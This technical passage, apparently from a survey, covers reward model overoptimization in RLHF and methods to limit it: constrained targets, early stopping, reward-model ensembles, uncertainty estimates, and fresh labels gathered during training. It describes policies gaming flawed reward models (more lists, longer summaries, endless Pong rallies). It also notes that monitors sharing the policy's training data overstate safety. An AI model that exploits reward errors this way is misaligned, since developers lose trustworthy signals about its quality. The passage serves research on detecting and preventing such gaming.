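Developers can also limit the proxy reward directly by no longer optimizing it once it is high enough. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term "proxy point" for the score beyond which further increases do harm. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether its intent matched. The gold reward was an average of other automatic measures.

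To find the proxy points, they ran ordinary training several times and recorded the gold reward along the way. They then fitted a polynomial surface to the gold reward as a function of the two proxy rewards, using only regions where they had enough data, and looked for the surface's maximum. This applies response surface methodology to the training process.

The new training objective kept the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each reward to its target. It beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and degraded less when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. A version that searched for the targets during a single run also worked well and used much less computation, although the range of plausible targets was small.

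With a single reward, aiming for a target score gives the same set of policies as a KL penalty. The policy closest to π_ref among those with a given average reward is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, and the target determines β. The improvement must therefore come from measuring the gold reward to choose the target. With several rewards, the targets also determine each reward's weight. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the true objective. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single language-model reward, repeated the search for the proxy point, and kept the most conservative result.

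Early stopping uses the same information more simply. The developer collects fresh human ratings at intervals and stops optimizing when the ratings decline. This catches both bias and variance error, as long as the raters notice the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues call it simple but expensive, and the number of ratings needed depends on how small a decline the developer wants to detect. If a model's win rate against a fixed opponent falls from 60% to 57%, the developer needs about 2,200 judgments at each checkpoint for the drop to reach twice its standard error. A fall to 50% takes only about 200. Early stopping is also awkward with several rewards, because each may stop being useful at a different time.

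### Moving the reference policy

Trust-region optimizers move the centre of the region after every successful step. A developer can do something similar by replacing the reference policy with the current policy and continuing. Without new evidence, however, this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k rounds give

π_ref · exp(k·r/β) / Z

which is what a single round would give with β/k. In the example of the dull and odd answers with β = 0.5, resetting the reference policy after each round takes the odd answer's share from 7% to 36%, 80%, 97% and then over 99%. Every round looks cautious, because the policy stays fairly close to the latest reference.

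Resetting the reference policy makes more sense when the reward directly checks the answer. ProRL, a training method that NVIDIA researchers published in 2025, periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the KL penalty doesn't stop progress. It trains on problems in mathematics, programming and other areas where a program can verify the result, so each new batch of answers is tested for correctness.

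## Can uncertainty estimates tell the optimizer where to stop?

They can when the reward model's errors come from too little data. Several models fitted to the same data will then tend to give an unfamiliar response different scores, and the optimizer can use the disagreement as a warning. If all the models make the same mistake, their scores will be similar and the optimizer will get no warning.

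### Maximizing a lower estimate

Pessimism means lowering each option's predicted value in proportion to its uncertainty, then choosing the option with the highest adjusted value. For example, Kleijnen and colleagues used a lower confidence limit to choose a step length.

In the earlier choice between one option known to be worth 1 and 100 worthless options whose estimates each had a standard error of 1, picking the highest estimate almost always gave a worthless option. If you first subtract two standard errors from each uncertain estimate, you pick the good option 87% of the time.

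Suppose that each option's true value lies within some margin w of its estimate, and that w differs between options. Choosing the highest estimate can lose as much as w_best + w_chosen compared with the best option, and the search tends to select options with a large w. Choosing the highest value of (estimate − w) can lose at most 2·w_best, however uncertain the worse options are. This pessimistic rule can still lose value when the best option is uncertain. The limit on the loss holds only if the margins are right for every option, including those far from the data.

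### Where the error bars come from

An ordinary reward model gives a response a single score with no error bar. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to get one is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the variance of their scores. The models often differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Full copies take a lot of memory, so *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten output layers on one shared network. This took about 9 gigabytes instead of 90, and the ten layers still gave different scores to the same response.

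Comparisons determine only the differences between a member's scores, so one member could score every response ten points higher than the rest do and never supply the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It replaces the fitted output weights η with a probability distribution over possible weights. The Laplace approximation makes this a normal distribution centred on the fitted weights, with covariance matrix H⁻¹, where

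H = λI + Σ p_k(1 − p_k) z_k z_k'

Here z_k is the feature difference in the k-th labelled pair, p_k is the model's probability that the chosen response wins, and λ comes from a penalty on large weights. For a new pair with feature difference z, the predicted difference in score has variance z'H⁻¹z. This is the leverage formula with each labelled pair weighted by p_k(1 − p_k). The weight is 0.25 when the model gives both responses an equal chance of winning and less than 0.05 when it gives either response a 95% chance.

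In the earlier example, the responses in 100 labelled pairs differed by 1 on one feature and by 0.1 on another. With λ = 1 and every p_k near one half, the diagonal entries of H are 26 and 1.25. The standard deviation of the score difference is then 0.2 points for a new pair that differs by 1 on only the first feature, and 0.9 points for one that differs by 1 on only the second.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds such a layer, with only about 512 parameters, to a trained reward model. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) also estimates uncertainty in the weights of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained in place of the whole network. Its method reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling more than an ensemble did. When the estimate covers only the last layer, it treats the features as fixed, so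 a strange response with ordinary features still gets a small error bar.

Quantile models instead learn the spread of rewards from the labels. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe a method by Dorka that learns a distribution of rewards for each response and optimizes its lower quantiles. Some of that spread may be real disagreement between people, which more data wouldn't remove. The spread is also a fitted prediction, so it can be wrong outside the sampled region.

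### Three rules and one formula

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum (worst-case optimization), and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ here is a penalty weight the developer chooses.

Suppose five reward models score one response at 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 0.3, and all five score a second response at 2.0. The first response ranks higher by mean score (2.5 against 2.0), but the second ranks higher by minimum score (2.0 against 0.3). The right choice depends on whether the fifth model's low score reflects a real fault in the first response.

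Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one expression. They treat the reward r as a random quantity with distribution p, which here gives each of the five scores a probability of 20%. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with a less favourable distribution Q but must pay β times the KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

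This is the same problem that gave the optimal policy, except that the reward has the opposite sign, so the solution has the same form, with Q proportional to p · exp(−r/β). With β = 1, the opponent raises the fifth model's weight from 20% to 80%, and the effective reward is 1.68.

When β is very large, moving away from p costs the opponent too much, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The five scores in the example are far from normal, and the approximation breaks down when β is small:

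| β | Exact formula | μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | −5.1 |

(The variance here divides the squared deviations by four. Dividing by five, as Coste and colleagues do, changes the last two approximations to 1.89 and −3.6.)

No reweighting of the five scores could bring their average below 0.3, so the ensemble does not justify a value of −5.1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default, because a handful of models is too few to estimate much about a distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

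The penalty can be strong. In the example of the dull and odd answers, if the dull answer's score is certain and β = 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the odd answer's score cancels its one-point lead. With β = 0.5, canceling the lead requires a standard deviation of 1.

Setting λ to 1/(2β) still leaves the developer with a penalty weight to choose, because the β in the opponent's problem and the β that keeps the policy near its reference are separate quantities. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity. They also give a Bayesian derivation that leads to β log E[exp(r/β)], which is 2.85 in the example with β = 1. Under this formula, uncertainty raises the effective reward, which can be useful for choosing what to measure next. The mathematics therefore doesn't require pessimism, which developers choose because they expect the optimizer to exploit errors.

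### Ensembles under optimization

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five proxies. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate annotator disagreement. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n up to 12,500, answers chosen by the ensembles had a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the single-model average with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Choosing answers by the ensemble's minimum score or with a variance penalty produced no overoptimization, but choosing by the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

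Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Taking the minimum across reward models or penalizing their variance reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the gain. The flipped labels were chosen at random, so the test favoured methods that detect error due to variance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether it matters how the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained a T5 language model five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. Among reward models of the same size, accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores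 to different responses more than half the time.

When a single reward model of the largest size chose the best of n summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summaries had a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. More cautious ways of combining the scores rarely did better than the mean.

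During reinforcement learning, the policies still exploited errors that the members shared. In a test of helpful answers, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data contained lists. That share rose to about half for policies trained on three of the members and for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Training on the ensemble also doubled the length of summaries of Reddit posts. When the reward was factual accuracy, training on every member led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

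The evaluation had a similar problem. The policy's scores declined less when the evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences than when it was PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on them. Checking the policy with a model fitted to the same data can therefore make the safeguard look better than it is.

### Errors that every model shares

Comparing the scores within an ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, just as standard errors can't reveal that a line has missed a bend. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose judge j's score is the true quality q plus an error e_j. For any function h of the response, a true quality of q + h with errors of e_j − h would produce exactly the same scores, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. If all five scores in the example rise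 by 2, so do the mean, the minimum and the result of the exact formula, while the variance stays the same.

For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

expected disagreement = σ² · (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. These two quantities always add up to σ². With four judges, raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 cuts the disagreement from 0.75σ² to 0.075σ², but the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.25σ² to 0.925σ². A developer watching only the disagreement would think the ensemble had become more reliable.

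Afrin and Shihab estimated that four real judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If all pairs of judges were equally correlated, the correlation ρ would be about 0.56, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy converges on the best policy for the true reward, but if the models share a bias, it converges on the best policy for the biased reward.

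The rule for combining judges' scores made little difference in Afrin and Shihab's test on 120 school mathematics problems. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem. Selecting answers by their mean score gave a correct one for 12 problems, compared with 13 each for the minimum score and an uncertainty penalty, and 9 for the best single judge. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the test couldn't detect small differences.

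An ensemble that varies only the seed can miss variance error too. Least squares has a single solution, so planes fitted to NIST's nine runs from different starting values would all give the same prediction at 50 °C and 500 minutes, even though the standard error there is about 29 points. Neural networks disagree because many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. To see the effect of noisy labels, a developer would also have to vary the data, for example by retraining on resampled comparisons. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member the full data because training on less produced worse models.

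Comparing models that differ more in form can reveal some bias error. For the response x − x²/4, a fitted line and a fitted parabola nearly agree between −1 and 1 but differ by 3.75 at x = 4. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, changing the pretraining seed changed the features the networks learned, but all the networks had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text and the same human labels.

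Detecting an error that every ensemble member shares requires a measurement from outside the ensemble. With only one outside judge, random noise in its scores looks like an error shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with independent errors can distinguish this noise from a shared error, but the method needs a lot of data. They calculated that a useful estimate on mathematics problems would require about 100,000 pairs of answers, and they had 80.

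### Three methods from 2026

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to stop the reward model from learning misleading features. The model's score is Σ θ_k Φ_k, where θ_k measures how strongly factor k is present in a response and Φ_k is that factor's weight across all responses. The θ_k and Φ_k can't be negative, and they have probability distributions instead of fixed values. The prior pushes most of them towards zero.

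With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training comparisons, the method raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.2% on new comparisons from the same source. On a different dataset, HHH-Alignment, it raised accuracy from 70.3% to 83.6%, while an ensemble of three ordinary models reached 72.2%. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123, which suggests that the method reduces a bias that an ensemble of ordinary models would probably share. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, the answers chosen by the new model kept a higher gold reward than those chosen by the ordinary model.

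The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Duan and colleagues report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over eight benchmarks for two language models, but they calculated these from incorrect starting averages. Their scores on the individual benchmarks give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the 7.5-point gain came from two benchmarks, on reading comprehension and trivia. GPT-4.1 rated the tuned version of the first model better in 50% of comparisons and the original better in 22%. That comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary reward model would have helped.

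Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adjust the policy's training and leave the reward model alone. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The advantage A_j is response j's score minus that average. If a small change in the reward model's output weights would reverse the sign of A_j, the method trusts it less. The smallest such change has length

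Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖φ_j − φ̄‖

where φ_j is the response's features and φ̄ is their average over the group. The method then multiplies A_j by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and two responses are both 2 units from the average features. If their advantages are 0.5 and 0.1, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1, so training makes the second response less likely even though it scored above average.

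The length ‖φ_j − φ̄‖ is the square root of what leverage would be if the labels had tested every feature equally well. This makes the method convenient for developers who don't have the reward model's training data. AdvPO, a 2024 method, does use that data to estimate uncertainty from the last layer's features. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's responses to reference responses, in percent:

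| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | Ensemble variance penalty | AdvPO | Sign method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
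| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty did worse than ordinary training on all four summary tests. Its three members were each smaller than the single reward model used by the other methods, which kept the total size similar. Larger members didn't help in the first test, though. Several entries come from a single run, and the differences in the last row are small compared with the variation between runs. Ono and colleagues also used the gold model to choose every method's settings.

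The sign method helped most when the reward model had the least training data, as one would expect if it mainly corrects variance error. With a KL penalty of only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the sign method.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) divides an action's estimated value by 1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h), where σ_m is the disagreement among value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. In a simulated grid with three traps that give a misleading reward, this reduced visits to the traps over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The mean reward fell from 166 to 1.23. Much of the lost reward came from the traps, but reaching the real goal gives a reward of 10, so the agent probably often failed to reach it.

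Division also requires a meaningful zero. An action valued at −2 rises to −1 when the divisor is 2, so greater uncertainty makes a bad action look better. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so the rule is hard to transfer to language models. Singha tested it only on grids and simulated robots. The method also assumes that the reward's error is never large where the measured uncertainty is small, which excludes shared errors by assumption.

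### Calibration outside the data

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if, for example, its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. Hahami and colleagues point out that ordinary preference labels make calibration harder, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference are both recorded as "A is better". They suggest training on stated degrees of confidence instead.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested calibration on process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished mathematics solution will reach the correct answer. The models overestimated this chance, especially for harder problems and for solutions by weaker language models. After calibration, their errors averaged roughly zero, even on competition problems unlike the calibration data. But a reward model can be right on average about a set of responses and still overrate the ones an optimizer picks.

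Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the model is right. The developer measures the model's errors on labelled examples left out of its training, then uses one of the larger errors as a margin. With 99 examples, the 90th smallest error will be at least as large as the error on a new response at least 90% of the time, provided that the new response comes from the same source as the examples.

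Optimization breaks that condition. Suppose the 10% of responses with errors above the margin are also the ones the reward model scores highest. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will then be one of them 81% of the time, so the margin's coverage falls from 90% to 19%.

*C-GRPO* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the distance between the old and new distributions. Coverage for a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above the minimum implied by that bound, even on graduate-level science questions, but those questions weren't chosen to exploit the model's errors. Another approach reweights the calibration examples by how much more likely each one is under the new policy than under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such weights are hard to evaluate, particularly in high dimensions, and that this has held back the use of conformal methods under distribution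 shift.

*UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration to put an ensemble's disagreement on a common scale for reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records. Its guarantee covers only situations like those in the records. Outside those situations, it relies on the members' predictions differing more, but Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all gave longer summaries higher scores.

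## How much does new data gathered during optimization help, and where should it be taken?

New labels help most in the first few rounds, when they cover responses the optimized policy has just begun to produce. In a controlled experiment, a few rounds of fresh labels prevented the collapse in gold reward seen with a single round, though some overoptimization remained. The most informative labels compare responses that differ in ways earlier labels didn't test but are close enough in quality that it's unclear which is better. Collecting more labels doesn't correct the labellers' own errors.

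### Labelling what the new policy writes

Developers optimize the policy a little against the current reward model, sample responses from the new policy, and have people or an AI compare them. They then refit the reward model and optimize again. Box and Wilson's experimenters worked similarly.

New labels gathered during optimization can make the reward model's mistakes easier to detect, as the example of the dull and odd answers shows. Suppose the reward model overrates the odd answer, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time. Two answers drawn from that policy include one of each kind about 2% of the time, so 1,000 labels contain about 20 comparisons that could expose the mistake. After a cautious step with β = 0.5, the odd answer's share is 7%, and 1,000 new labels contain about 130 such comparisons. If the dull answer is really one point better, judges will choose it 73% of the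 time. Twenty comparisons estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and 130 comparisons reduce the error to 4 points.

A large step with β = 0.1 would raise the odd answer's share above 99%. Two draws from the new policy would then nearly always both be the odd answer, so the developer would have to pair the new policy's answers with the old policy's to discover the mistake.

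In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons. When they tested a reward predictor that learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, agents did poorly and some behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. A reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it has seen, so when Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it collected preferences in weekly batches and had recent versions of the chat model write the responses.

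Collecting new data and refitting the reward model is now ordinary practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as rarely a single pass, because developers keep updating the preference data, test prompts and reward models. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their method closely resembles response surface methodology. They sample conversations around the current model, train reward models to "interpolate the contours", and look for a step large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting.

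Nie and colleagues based their main reward on trained annotators' comparisons, because signals from users, such as emoji reactions, remained noisy even after extensive filtering. They also filtered out pairs of responses that differed too much in length or number of emoji, so that the reward model wouldn't learn either as a proxy for quality. After the public launch, they compared each new model with a baseline in a seven-day A/B test. Seven of the eight models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

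The A/B tests work like confirmation runs, because they measure what Meta was trying to increase. They don't isolate the effect of fresh labels, since each generation changed other things too. Higher engagement also doesn't necessarily mean that the conversations were good for users.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, replaced annotators with a 7-billion-parameter gold model to isolate the effect of repeated rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimized against it. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

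In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, when each round's policy started from the original instruction-tuned model, the gold reward stayed positive even at those distances, whether the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far, a sample of them, or only the latest batch. The latest batch was no larger than the first, so the improvement can't have come only from having more data, and it also mattered which policy had written the responses. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

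Most methods gained little after the third round, and all still showed slight overoptimization after the fourth. Average scores also made the reward models look better than they were. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two still diverged at large distances.

When each round continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the instruction-tuned model, policies that overoptimized early didn't recover. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then their responses varied less, which left later training less to select from. Starting each round partway back towards the previous starting point helped on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A trust-region optimizer avoids this problem by rejecting steps that fail. Without that check, developers can save earlier versions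 of the policy and return to one.

Wolf and colleagues used the same gold model to provide labels and to measure success, so their experiment shows how well the loop corrects a reward model when the labeller is always right.

### The policy's own responses or a fixed set?

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compared fresh and fixed data for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO. A separate reward model labeled the data. Before training, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.0%. Three passes over fixed data raised it to 41.3%. Three rounds of training on new responses from the current model raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2% and 45.4%, so each round added less than the one before.

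Part of such an advantage can come from more labels. In the paper's summarization test, one policy trained on five new batches, while the other trained on the first batch five times.

A method called REBEL, which uses each round's policy as the reference policy for the next, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues had predicted a decline because each change of reference weakens the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

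Their theory explains the value of fresh data through coverage. The first batch has to be large enough to contain some good responses. The updated policy then produces such responses more often, which makes the next batch more informative. If C measures how poorly the initial policy covers the target policy and ε is the error the developer will accept, learning only from the initial policy's responses takes about C/ε² labels in the worst case. Learning from fresh responses as well takes about C log(1/ε). For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, fresh responses reduce the number of labels from 100,000 to a few thousand. The proof assumes that the policy family contains the target policy and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

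A policy's own responses aren't always the best training data, though. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds each. The fixed data consisted of responses from a public dataset, UltraFeedback, and one preference model labelled everything. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on the same benchmark, in percent:

| First round, then second round | Llama 3, 8B | Zephyr, 7B |
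|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 8 |
| Fixed, fixed | 28 | 24 |
| Fixed, own | 41 | 33 |
| Own, fixed | 36 | 22 |
| Own, own | 45 | 19 |

Llama 3 gained more from its own responses than from the fixed data in every case. Zephyr, which started out much weaker, did best when it learned from the fixed data first. Phi-2, the smallest model, hardly improved, and it got slightly worse after a first round of training on its own responses.

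Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied data early in training and high-quality data later. This is consistent with the need for a good first batch. If both of a weak model's answers are poor, labelling them gives little information about what a good answer would look like.

### Which pairs to label

Generating responses is cheap compared with having people judge them, so a developer can produce a large pool and label only the most informative pairs. Suppose that pair k has feature difference z_k and receives a share w_k of the labels. Let

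M = Σ w_k z_k z_k'

After n labels, a pair with feature difference z has leverage z'M⁻¹z/n. The shares in a D-optimal design maximize the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for the reward model's weights. The shares in a G-optimal design minimize the largest leverage of any pair in the pool.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that these two goals lead to the same designs, and that under these designs the largest value of z'M⁻¹z is exactly d, the number of features. The proof that it can't be smaller is short. Whatever the shares, the average of z'M⁻¹z over the labelled pairs is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is d, and the largest value can't be below the average.

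A linear reward model with 4,096 features and 100,000 well-chosen labels would have a maximum leverage of about 0.04. If the two responses in each labelled pair are about equally good, the standard error of a score difference is at most about 0.4 points for any pair in the pool.

The guarantee covers only the pool. For a parabola fitted on inputs between −1 and 1, the best design puts a third of the runs at each of −1, 0 and 1. The leverage times the number of runs then never exceeds 3 in that interval, but it is 57 at x = 2. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover the optimized policy therefore has to add that policy's responses to the pool.

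Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from an optimal design calculated before training. They prove that two rounds are then enough, regardless of how well the initial policy covers the target. Computing the design requires solving a separate problem for every prompt, and their experiments don't test the design. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose comparisons in batches because asking people for feedback after every update is impractical. Choosing each batch by a D-optimal rule gave similar performance with significantly fewer comparisons.

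Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria depend only on the width of a confidence interval. If the interval for one response's lead runs from 2 to 6 points, it is wide but the winner is clear, whereas an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is narrow but leaves the winner uncertain. Zhao and Jun collect more labels for pairs that might be ties, which improved on earlier methods on real preference datasets. However, they aim to predict the winner of every pair, and a policy is barely worse if it picks the wrong one of two nearly equal responses.

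Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose pairs for the quality of the final policy instead of the accuracy of the reward model. They prove that a policy trained with DPO falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

trace(I · M⁻¹) / n

Here M uses the feature differences of DPO's implicit reward, and I measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. They also prove that no method of estimating the policy from the same labels can improve on this expression by more than a constant factor.

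Suppose there are two features, each pair differs in only one of them, and an error in the first feature's weight lowers the policy's performance 100 times as much as an equal error in the second's. If a share w of the labels goes to the first feature, the trace is 100/w + 1/(1 − w). The D-optimal design splits the labels equally, which gives a trace of 202. The split that minimizes the trace is 10 to 1, which gives 121, so the developer needs 40% fewer labels for the same guarantee. Hoel and Levine used the same calculation to divide runs in the proportions 1:3:3.

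In simulations with 12 features, the method's shortfall was 4 to 44% smaller than that of an earlier method based on D-optimal design. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly, since common responses aren't necessarily informative. Han and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on about half of a human preference dataset. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's outputs more often when the method had selected the training pairs than when they were selected arbitrarily. Arbitrary selection is a weak baseline. The method also relies on the reference policy being close to the best one, because the developer has to choose the pairs before seeing any labels.

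### Labels for the best responses

Optimization concentrates on responses with high scores, so the reward model's mistakes matter most on those responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns each of the reference policy's responses a true quality between 0 and 1, equal to the share of responses it beats, and treats the proxy reward as some reordering of those values. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then takes 63% of its responses from the top tenth by proxy reward and less than 1% from the bottom half.

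If the reward model ranks all responses correctly, the new policy's average response beats 90% of the reference policy's responses. Reversing the ranking within the worse half of responses barely lowers this figure, to 89.8%, while reversing it within the better half lowers it to 60%. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell which ranking the reward model has learned.

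Excellent responses are rare in the reference policy's output, so they are hard to collect. A stronger model can supply them, but a reward model may learn to recognize superficial features of the stronger model's writing. When Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 such responses to the training data of an ordinary reward model, the reward model became no better at guiding the policy.

To refine a rubric, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring answers to a prompt, identified what set them apart, and added this as a criterion. For one medical question, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

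On health questions, policies trained with the initial rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model. Refining each rubric with one pair of merely good answers raised the win rate to 22.4%. Using one pair of excellent answers raised it to 26.5%, and using four varied pairs of excellent answers raised it to 34.4%. In long training runs, performance peaked early and then fell quickly with the initial rubrics, but the decline came much later with the most refined ones.

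GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so its errors could inflate the win rates. The score on the physician-written HealthBench also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35. But the refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half the pairs of strong answers, counting ties as errors.

### When uncertainty is a reason to try something

Pessimism makes sense when choosing an option to deploy, but an option whose value is uncertain can be the best one to measure next.

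Suppose option A is known to be worth 5, and option B has an estimated value of 4 with a standard error of 3. Deploying B would lose a point on average. But if the developer can measure B exactly before choosing, the expected value of the final choice is 5.76. B turns out to be better than A 37% of the time, and otherwise the developer keeps A. The average gain from such a measurement is

s · [φ(u) − u · (1 − Φ(u))], with u = (best known value − estimate)/s

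where s is the standard error and φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. If B's standard error were only 0.5, the measurement would be worth about 0.004, roughly 180 times less.

Bayesian optimization applies this reasoning repeatedly. It fits a model that gives a prediction and a standard error at every untested point. The model is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby points have similar values. The optimizer then measures the point with the largest expected gain, or the one with the highest upper confidence limit, which is the prediction plus a multiple of its standard error, and refits the model. A pessimistic rule subtracts that multiple instead.

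Optimism has another advantage while data are still coming in. If the model overrates an option, the optimizer measures it, and the result corrects the estimate. A pessimistic rule can leave an error in place indefinitely, because the optimizer doesn't try options the rule underrates. Once measurement stops, the argument for optimism no longer applies, because an overrated option goes straight to users.

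For language models, an exploration bonus serves the same purpose as the upper confidence limit. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the reward model is trained to maximize its fit to the labels plus a small multiple of the highest penalized reward that any policy could earn from it. Among reward models that fit about equally well, this favours the one with the highest achievable penalized reward, and the extra reward goes to responses that the labels constrain little. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead draw reward weights at random, varying them most in the directions that the labels constrain least, and optimize the policy for the drawn weights.

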